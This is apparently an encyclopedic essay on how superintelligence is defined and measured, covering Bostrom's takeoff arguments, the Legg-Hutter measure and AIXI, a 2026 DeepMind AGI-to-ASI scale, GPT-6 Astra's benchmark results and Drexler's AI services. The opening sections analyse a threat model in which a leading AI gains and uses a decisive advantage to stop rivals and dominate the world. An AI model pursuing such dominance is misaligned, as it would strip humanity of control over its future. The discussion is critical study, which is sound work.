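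A takeoff produces one dominant power if it is short compared with the leading project's head start. Bostrom compared six strategic technologies of the twentieth century and found that the runner-up was between about one month behind, for human spaceflight, and five years behind, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States did. If an AI project can go from human level to strong superintelligence in a day, a project with a one-month lead finishes before any other starts. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, several projects go through it at the same time, even if the leader started four years earlier.

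In a moderate-length takeoff, the shape of the curve also matters. Suppose it takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months after the leader, the leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Their takeoffs overlap for six months, yet the leader finishes with what Bostrom considers a decisive advantage.

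The leader must also keep its lead while rivals copy its ideas, steal its secrets and hire away its staff. Bostrom expects an AI to be better at preventing this than a human organisation would be, because its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. But this helps only once the AI is doing most of the work, because until then people run the project, and they can change employers.

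Finally, the leader has to use its advantage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom attributes such restraint to the cost of a war, people's dislike of risking everything, and the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. He argues that an AI might have no aversion to risk and, if it is a single unified agent, no fellow conspirators to fear.

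The idea of one all-important machine therefore depends on three predictions: the takeoff will be short compared with the leader's head start, the leader will keep its lead, and it will use that lead to stop everyone else. All three could be true, but if any is false, there could be a dozen superintelligences that each meet Bostrom's definition.

Even if they are all true, the first superintelligence need not be the machine that ends up in control. One laboratory might be the first to build an AI that far exceeds every individual human, but a rival with a better design might then overtake it and reach strong superintelligence sooner. Bostrom's examples of a singleton also include a world democracy and a set of strong, self-enforcing global norms, so the singleton need not be a machine.

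### Does "intelligence" keep the same meaning?

One critic argues that the book works only by shifting between three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans do; in the equations, a single quantity that can rise and fall; and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

According to this critic, the argument for a takeoff depends on two of these meanings. Like Good's argument, it infers that a machine superior at every cognitive task would also be superior at designing AI. But humans have many different cognitive abilities, and there may be no single quantity for the AI to increase. A machine that scored very high on some general measure might still be useless at AI research.

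The objection also concerns the AI's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The critic finds this plausible for a machine that is merely good at planning. But an AI that could do everything humans do would also be able to think about moral dilemmas and question its own aims, and the critic thinks it very unlikely that such an AI would go on caring only about paperclips. If so, the alarming abilities and the absurd goal would belong to different machines.

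The part about growth has a good answer. Self-reinforcing growth doesn't require a single quantity. Suppose that skill at theory, a, speeds up improvement in skill at programming, b, and the other way round:

da/dt = b, db/dt = a

If they start out equal, both grow exponentially, although neither equation has a term for intelligence. Bostrom expects an early self-improving AI to be good mainly at mathematics, programming and similar work, and to use those skills to build the abilities it lacks, including empathy and political judgement. On this account, self-improvement can begin before the AI has intelligence in the sense of broad competence.

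The critic is still right that someone has to show that the abilities improve one another. If designing AI also requires a third skill that improves slowly, such as judging which experiments are worth running, then rapid gains in theory and programming will mostly go unused until that skill catches up. And skill at programming may not be enough for an AI to learn political judgement. That might take years of experience with people, which fast chips would not shorten.

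As for goals, a system can think about a moral question without being moved by the answer, just as a person can understand moral philosophy very well and still behave badly. Bostrom warns against packing every admirable quality into the idea of intelligence, and describes an organisation that can solve almost any intellectual problem yet neglects the risks that destroy it. This reply works better for his 2014 definition than for his 1998 one, which listed general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel. Under the earlier definition, a brilliant paperclip-maker with no wisdom might not have counted as a superintelligence, but it would have been just as dangerous.

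### Which abilities matter?

Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities involved in increasing intelligence, a point that applies to Bostrom's definition as well as Good's. He then concentrates on prediction, which he considers essential to all of these abilities, and asks how far an AI could improve its predictions by modifying itself.

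Benthall models the AI as a reasoner that starts with a prior, its initial assumptions about the world, and updates it by Bayes' theorem as data come in. The AI could make its calculations more accurate until they were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve the prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the AI has not learned from data. Better data would help, but the AI has to get them from the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone will not produce an intelligence explosion, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

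Benthall also points out that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving an AI, might increase with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance and the effort going into the AI both rise in proportion to its intelligence, they eventually cancel out, and the AI improves at a steady rate. Benthall says that Bostrom does not mention this possibility, but Bostrom does write in his book that the easiest improvements often come first, and he calls the result increasing recalcitrance. He argues that a fast takeoff could still happen if effort grew quickly enough. Benthall's algebra shows that effort would have to keep growing faster than recalcitrance.

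Bostrom can accept that an AI needs only a few abilities to start an intelligence explosion. He says much the same about the early self-improving AI, whose essential skill is making AI more intelligent. But that skill alone would not let an AI dominate the world. For that it would need to plan, persuade people, break into computers or develop new technology, all of which Bostrom lists among the powers a superintelligence could have. The abilities that start an explosion therefore do not determine what the AI could do by the end of it.

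Benthall's limits on prediction are also less restrictive than they look. Perfect calculation sets a ceiling, but his model does not show how far below it today's systems are, or how far above human performance it lies. The limits on hardware and data apply to an AI that cannot get more of either, whereas Bostrom expects the project to buy more computers as soon as its AI looks promising. Benthall himself says the difficulty of getting hardware and data depends on the AI's surroundings.

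The limit on the prior disappears if the project can build a new machine. Developers, or the AI itself, can design a dozen successors with different starting assumptions, test them all, and keep the one that predicts best. Bostrom's takeoff could therefore happen through a long series of machines that never change their own priors, a case that Benthall's argument about one machine rewriting itself doesn't cover.

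## Google DeepMind's scale from human-level AI to superintelligence (2026)

Bostrom compared superintelligence with the best individual minds in some passages and with all of humanity in others. *From AGI to ASI*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and have since revised, compares it with something in between, a large organisation of experts. The paper also places human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuous scale, based on a measure of intelligence that two of its fourteen authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised almost twenty years earlier.

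### The bar for superintelligence

The paper sets AGI at the level of the median human. Current models already outperform people at many tasks but are not general enough, so according to the paper, the first AGI will probably be superhuman at many tasks. Its timing would then depend on how quickly AI improves at the tasks it still does badly, rather than on further progress at those it already does well.

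An ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. In the paper's example, the AI must do reliably better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work, and the paper compares a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The AI also needs a deadline, perhaps a tenth of the time that the experts get, because outperforming them would not be impressive if it took the AI a century.

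The experts may organise themselves in whatever way works best, including by giving the whole task to one person. This answers Bostrom's doubt that an office full of hack writers could equal *In Search of Lost Time*. The paper's group can draw on all of humanity, so it can have the best living novelist write alone. A group with that option never does worse than its best member, so an AI that outperforms the group also outperforms every individual.

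The paper compares its terms with the five levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its term "AGI" corresponds to their "Competent AGI". Their top level requires an AI only to outperform every individual human, not groups of humans.

*From AGI to ASI* also considers an AI that is as good as human experts across a broad set of tasks, but no better. Such an AI would have broader expertise than any one person, since nobody is an expert in law, surgery, algebra and Korean poetry at once. The paper says it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, and places it between what it calls AGI and ASI.

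| Level | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| AGI | Match the median human at most cognitive tasks |
| Broad expertise | Match human experts across a broad set of tasks |
| Top level of Morris and colleagues | Beat every individual human |
| ASI | Beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work for ten years with 2010 technology |
| Universal AI | Earn the highest possible average reward over all computable tasks |

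The last row is a theoretical limit that no computer can reach. Any of the three rows above it could be called "superintelligence", and a different company might reach each one first.

### Why the technology stops at 2010

Any definition that compares AI with people has to say which tools the people may use. Textbooks and better technology make people more capable, so the human level keeps rising. If people may use any tool, no AI can count as superintelligent, because people could build an ASI of their own and have it do the task. The paper limits people to 2010 technology partly to rule this out. It judges that tens of thousands of experts starting with that technology could not build an ASI within ten years. Nobody had built one by 2020, which supports that judgment.

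The fixed date also distinguishes this definition from one based on human obsolescence, which may seem simpler. Under that definition, an AI would be superintelligent once people working with it did no better than the AI alone. Any small contribution people could still make would therefore delay the arrival of superintelligence. An AI could cure most diseases in a year and still not qualify, because doctors could slightly improve the leaflets it wrote for patients.

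Human obsolescence could also be too easy a standard to meet, if "obsolete" means that nobody would pay people to do the work. A cheap AI of ordinary ability might put most office workers out of a job without outperforming any expert. Comparing AI with the experts of 2010 gives more sensible results, since the machine that cures diseases would probably pass and the cheap office AI would fail.

But under a fixed standard, an AI could count as an ASI without being far ahead of the people around it, because human research fields have kept improving since 2010, partly by using AI. Bostrom's comparison with the organisations of the early twenty-first century has the same odd consequence. Someone who wants to know whether an AI could overpower its contemporaries should compare it with them and their tools, even though that standard keeps changing.

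A bigger problem is that nobody can hold the contest. Every task would require tens of thousands of experts and ten years, and experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. One could instead give an AI only what experts in a field knew in 2010 and compare its results with what they had found by 2020. But an AI trained on later papers would already have the answers, so someone would have to train a new one on nothing written after 2010.

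Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar test in 2025. He asked whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said that current AI clearly could not. An AI that passed would show a rare kind of creativity, but it would have matched an individual genius and not necessarily a whole research field.

*From AGI to ASI* accepts that its definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". It adds that people might not recognise an ASI if they had one, and certainly wouldn't if they gave it only mundane tasks. One way to measure AI above human level is to make AIs compete with one another, as programmers already do with chess engines. Such contests show which of two AIs is better, but not whether either could beat a human research field. The paper considers how to measure general ability above human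 level an unsolved problem.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

The paper gives no exact thresholds for AGI and ASI. It argues that it does not need them, because intelligence forms a continuum and ASI only has to be well above AGI. The continuum comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In mathematical form:

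Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action. It can be a program or a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game, a puzzle or a job can all take this form.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer can describe, chances included, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
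- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros in a row are simple in this sense, because a short program can print them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
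- Υ is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, a question on an intelligence test might be which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that guess 10.

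*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the choice of weights can determine which of two AIs is more intelligent under the measure.

### Two agents and three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the other two, while agent B does fairly well in all three.

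| | First environment | Second | Third | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.5125 |

With the first set of weights, A's score is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525, which is higher than B's. With the weights reversed, B scores almost twice as high as A. If superintelligence began at a score of 0.5, only A would qualify under the first set of weights and only B under the second, although neither agent had changed.

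A single score can also hide large differences between agents. With the first set of weights, an agent C that scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would get 0.475, the same as B, even though C is useless in the third environment and B does reasonably well there. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that agents with similar scores may have very different abilities, unless they are at the very top of the scale.

An agent that is better at every task scores higher whatever the weights, so an agent D that scored 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7 would beat both A and B. The paper's bar for ASI is roughly this, since the AI has to outperform the experts at virtually all tasks. Its informal definition is therefore less sensitive to the choice of weights than the formal measure meant to support it, though "virtually" still leaves room for argument about an AI that falls short at a few tasks.

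### The choice of reference machine

In the real measure, the weights come from program lengths, which depend on the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. A game that takes one line of code on one machine may take a page on another.

The choice of machine usually matters little for Kolmogorov complexity. One machine can simulate another using a translation program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of that translator. In the Legg-Hutter measure, however, a few extra bits have a large effect, because ten extra bits divide a weight by about a thousand. In the example, changing the first and third environments by only two bits each was enough to reverse the weights.

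As an extreme, artificial example, suppose we alter an ordinary reference machine so that the one-bit program "0" produces a game of chess and every other program needs an extra "1" at the front. The new machine can still run everything the old one could. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and every other environment has half its old weight. The old weights added up to less than 1, so the new weights of everything except chess add up to less than 1/2. A program that always wins at chess and fails at everything else would therefore outscore an agent that is perfect at everything except chess.

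*Universal Intelligence* accepts that changing the reference machine can change which agents rank higher. It suggests allowing only simple machines, which would exclude the one with chess built in. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents that can handle many kinds of environment. That is plausible for an agent like D, but it helps less in comparing A with B, and in 2007 they knew of no elegant way to choose the right machine. *From AGI to ASI* still says that the choice may matter in practice.

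### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and initially gives simpler environments higher probabilities, using the same weights as the measure. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

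AIXI's top ranking is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI. Someone who rejects the measure's weights has no reason to regard AIXI as the perfect agent.

AIXI also doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and nothing for answering "No". After a few rounds any intelligent player will say "Yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. An agent scores well on the measure by making the choices most likely to succeed given what it knows, so a very intelligent agent can still do worse in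 some environments than a less intelligent one that gets lucky.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate the measure exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had suggested estimating it by generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in each, and giving shorter programs more weight. But this covers only a finite sample of environments, so it can miss abilities and failures that appear in others.

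AIXI's initial probabilities depend on the reference machine, so each machine has its own version of AIXI at the top of its own scale. "The agent with the highest possible score" therefore doesn't pick out exactly one superintelligence, even as an ideal that nobody can build.

### Where people belong on the scale

Deep Blue can only play chess, a single environment with a small weight, so it gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats those. This ranking suits a definition of general intelligence, which should give little credit for excellence at one game.

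Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would fall on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they thought a human might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. This is a serious gap in a measure that is supposed to support the terms AGI and ASI, since the DeepMind paper defines both by comparison with humans. Without knowing the scores of a median human and a research field, nobody can say whether the field's score is slightly higher or ten times as high. The paper does say that it doesn't use the score literally.

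The measure also ignores speed. Agent and environment take turns, so the environment waits for as long as the agent needs to think. Speed is one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but his brain emulation that runs ten thousand times faster than the original would choose the same actions and get the same score. Under the paper's informal standard, the contest with the experts of 2010, that speed would be an enormous advantage.

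In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026), who also works at Google DeepMind, doubts that one number can capture intelligence. He regards formal accounts of intelligence as idealisations worth studying, not as foundations for the field. In his view, intelligence varies along several dimensions, including learning, planning, reasoning and the efficient use of resources. He thinks experts disagree so sharply about the same systems partly because they are judging different abilities. For example, Geoffrey Hinton has said that large language models understand language as humans do, while Yann LeCun has said that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat.

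If Nguyen is right, the continuum has several dimensions, rather than being a single line on which one of any two AIs is ahead unless they tie. A can be ahead on one dimension and B on another, and neither is more intelligent overall until somebody decides how much each dimension counts.

### Drawing a line on a continuum

Even with the weights settled, someone has to choose where superintelligence begins. The paper sets the bar at what 30,000 experts could do in ten years, but it could have chosen 3,000 experts and five years. That would be a twentieth as much work, so an earlier and weaker AI might have qualified as the first ASI. No fact about intelligence makes either bar the correct one, and the paper gives its numbers only as a rough guide.

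The paper also gives reasons to doubt that events will make it obvious where to draw the line. It suggests that human-level AI may not transform society in a single step, and that a series of transformations is a more apt picture. With low confidence, it predicts that AI will either level off before AGI or pass relatively smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. If the transition is smooth, many systems would be close to any line that people drew. The paper does not rule out an intelligence explosion, which could make the transition much faster.

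*From AGI to ASI* notes that at least some apparent jumps in AI ability may come from the way researchers measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps and an AI fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks might report a breakthrough, although the AI's accuracy on each step had risen by only fifteen percentage points.

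A chosen cutoff can still be useful. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody's judgement changes on that birthday. An exact age is much better than having officials assess each voter's maturity. Similarly, if everyone agreed on the tasks, the weights and the pass mark, they could agree on which AI passed first. But that AI need not be very different from the ones that fell just short.

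A rough threshold is enough for the paper's purposes. For example, the paper asks whether a million copies of an AGI could together amount to an ASI, and the exact threshold hardly affects how to investigate that. A legal threshold has to meet stricter conditions. The voting age works because anyone can check a date of birth and because little harm follows if some 17-year-olds would have voted wisely. Nobody can check whether an AI would beat 30,000 experts from 2010, and an AI that fell just short might be nearly as dangerous as one that passed. A regulator who wanted to act in time would need a lower threshold that testers could measure, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, even if nobody would call an AI that reached it superintelligent.

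## GPT-6 Astra and the uneven abilities of current systems

Computers have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, and the best chess programs beat every grandmaster. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The company's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Without it, biologists have to work out the shape through laborious experiments. Each of these systems is useful only in its own field.

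Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, calls such a program a "savant", a computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. Following Bostrom, he defines a superintelligence as a system that does so in virtually all domains. In his illustration of twenty domains, the savant exceeds humans in two and the superintelligence in seventeen, so neither term fits a system that exceeds humans in nine.

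A person who uses a savant can make up for what it lacks. Sotos considers such pairs a more urgent danger than superintelligence, because someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could supply the malice and the laboratory, and would need software only to design the microbe. He also argues that savants for biotechnology must arrive before superintelligence, since a superintelligence has to excel at biotechnology too, but this doesn't follow, because biology could be the last field in which an AI overtakes people, in which case it would become a superintelligence at the same moment. His point about urgency doesn't depend on that argument, since savants already exist.

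### What the tests measure

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, 2026, is harder to classify than AlphaFold because it does far more kinds of work and its results range from near-perfect to poor. Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Erdős result comes from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests.

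| Test | What the AI has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 | 3% (2 of 68) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer specialist questions from many academic fields | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
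| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Do the same with flaws from the previous three months | 39% |

Both mathematics tests are hard, but only the Erdős test used problems that nobody had solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant only for top experts. For the Erdős test, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, chose unsolved ones he considered important and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another, each for under $250, while four other leading models solved none.

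Astra's 3% score came from solving two problems that no one had solved before. Bloom had left every solved problem off the list, so the human score was zero. This comparison is unfair to mathematicians, who have settled hundreds of Erdős's other problems, and it doesn't show that Astra is better at mathematics than the whole profession.

The score also depends on the rules. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős conjecture, its proof ran to 18 pages and the Lean version to 1.2 million lines. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, though it solved two of those five in only one of three attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, many in a single OpenAI release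 of over 700 proofs.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra did worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.0%. A reader of TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* objected that no human could reach 57%. That is very likely true of any one person, since nobody has studied all the subjects the exam covers. A team with a specialist in each subject might do much better.

The two security scores may also differ because some of the perfect score reflects memory. OpenAI added the newer set of flaws because it was concerned that exposure to older ones might have affected the results. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

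### One model, two scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of how well an AI copes with something new. The AI plays small turn-based games and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score rewards both finishing and using few moves. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who between them solved every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of moves among the players who completed it.

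Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another harness, the Provider Adapter, on the same set of games with the same weights. In the standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. In the adapter, it also kept its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations. Astra's score in the adapter depended little on how much it reasoned before each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

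OpenAI's launch page put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how Sol improved once it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. The Decoder gives the improved score as 38.3%. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, accepted such settings as long as the company had not developed them for the test and all its customers could use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

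ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter shows what one model can do with the features its maker built for it. It is less clear which score should be compared with the human one. The people in the trials had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, which a model in the standard harness cannot do. In this respect the adapter seems closer to human conditions. ARC Prize nonetheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

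Any statement of how capable Astra is must therefore specify the software around it. Changing that software might even reverse a ranking of models. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official 30.16%. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that NVIDIA's software reached 100% on the 25 public games. Vendors' claims about their own products deserve caution, and developers can study public games in advance. But if Strands Agents is right, a weaker model with better software matches Astra's best result and easily beats Astra's result in the standard harness.

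### Counting the domains

Whether an AI exceeds humans in "virtually all domains" depends on how one divides the domains. Suppose an AI is far ahead of people in mathematics, programming and hacking, but not in writing, teaching, negotiation, management or judging what a client wants. It is ahead in three domains out of eight. If we divide mathematics into twenty branches and programming into ten specialities, as a university might, the same AI is ahead in 31 domains out of 36. That is 86%, slightly more than the 17 out of 20 (85%) for Sotos's superintelligence.

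Even with a fixed list of domains, someone has to decide how much each one counts, as with the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. An economist might weight each domain by the wages people earn in it, and a security agency by the damage an AI could do with it. An AI that the economist considered mediocre could therefore alarm the agency. Legislators who define superintelligence by its range of abilities also have to choose how to weight them.

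An AI could also cross the line without anyone being able to say when. Sol's score tripled because OpenAI turned on two settings, not because it trained a better model. If the line had been 30%, Sol might have crossed it when its training finished, when OpenAI released it, or when somebody first tried those settings. Test results also depend on chance. Astra settled one of the Erdős conjectures in two of four attempts, so a tester who tried only once could easily have recorded a failure.

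An AI may have an ability that nobody has thought to test. In August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten advances in mathematics. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Sol and Claude Fable then proved one of the same results in their ordinary chat windows. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to an Anthropic mathematician, a public version of Fable reproduced roughly half of the ten within a day. Those models may have had the ability for some time before anyone asked them the right question. There may be no good test for skills such as management, so an AI might overtake people in the last remaining domain without anyone measuring it.

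One model also does not have to lead in every domain. In September, Astra led on FrontierMath and Fable 5.1 led on Humanity's Last Exam. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with a score of 65. A customer who can switch between models might get superhuman performance in virtually all domains before any single model offers it.

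### Has AGI arrived?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on launch day by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Accounts differ on how much the company claimed. Franzen reports that OpenAI said Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece in Entrepreneur, says that OpenAI never called the model AGI, and attributes the declaration that "AGI has arrived" to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Both men had commercial reasons for enthusiasm. Nvidia sells the chips, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the launch came before a planned stock-market listing.

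OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An uneven system could meet this definition, since "most" leaves room for weaknesses. The most relevant evidence would be a result on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, but OpenAI gave none for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. When GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, OpenAI said that it scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on a newer version of the test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That comparison does not show whether either model outperforms people.

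ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, an AI is not AGI if there is even one human skill it cannot learn. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned from the start that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It also notes that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

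Even so, the results weaken an older objection. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones judged that AI systems did not meet definitions of AGI based on how efficiently a system learns. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Anyone who still rejects the claim on those grounds has to make the different, though reasonable, argument that learning small games is too narrow a test.

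Mathematicians took the mathematical results in August seriously. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were "changing dramatically" how mathematicians do research. According to eWeek, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also applauded Astra, but warned that success at checkable mathematics does not prove general scientific reasoning ability. Mathematics gives a developer right-or-wrong feedback and an endless supply of practice problems, while cancer research and military strategy do not.

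This explains part of Astra's profile, since some of its best scores are in mathematics and hacking, where software can check whether an attempt succeeded. It can't explain all of it, because the questions in Humanity's Last Exam also have definite answers, and Astra got more than two-fifths of them wrong.

### Will the unevenness shrink?

Some observers expect AI to overcome its weaknesses one after another. thezvi quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thinks almost nobody takes seriously the possibility that models will keep "plowing through every discipline the way they’re plowing through math". Results on ARC-AGI-3 support that possibility. Before launching the test in March 2026, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, but six months after the launch Astra needed fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra raised the score in the standard harness from 62.7% to 70.3% in under three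 months.

The same model also gives reasons for doubt. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Every, a company whose thirty staff try new models on their own work, found that the model writes clearly worse than earlier ones. Several users who praised it were working on mathematics or other hard technical problems. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit Marcus's explanation. They would also count against calling the model superintelligent under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which included general wisdom.

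Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether the unevenness is shrinking, because their designers look for things that AI can't yet do. Bloom picked unsolved problems, and ARC Prize is considering what its next tests should measure now that Astra has mastered the current one. Some scores will therefore stay low as long as designers can find hard enough tasks. But most tests cover skills that are easy to mark, so a serious weakness at managing people might not show up in any of them.

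An AI can also become superintelligent without its abilities becoming more even. Suppose the human level is 1 in every field, and an AI scores 10 in mathematics and 0.5 in judgement. If both scores increase tenfold, to 100 and 5, its judgement score is still one-twentieth of its mathematics score, but the AI is now far better than people at both. Anyone who expects poor judgement to limit what an AI can do should therefore compare its judgement with a human's, not with its own mathematical ability.

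## Eric Drexler's AI services, and whether a superintelligence is one system or many

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI services could do virtually every task at a superhuman level, even if no single AI among them could do everything. Similarly, a customer who can switch between AI models gets good work in more fields than any one model covers well.

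### General ability without a general agent

In Drexler's account, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He expects most services to be bounded, with a defined job and limited time and computing power. In his example, a program might translate better if it knew more history, chemistry and psychology than any human translator, but its job would still end when it finished the text, and acquiring money or power would only slow it down.

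Drexler calls the end state comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Together, the services can do any task people want done, because they include a service that develops new ones. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoids the term AGI because people usually take it to mean an agent, a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. In his picture, agents are among the products the services can make.

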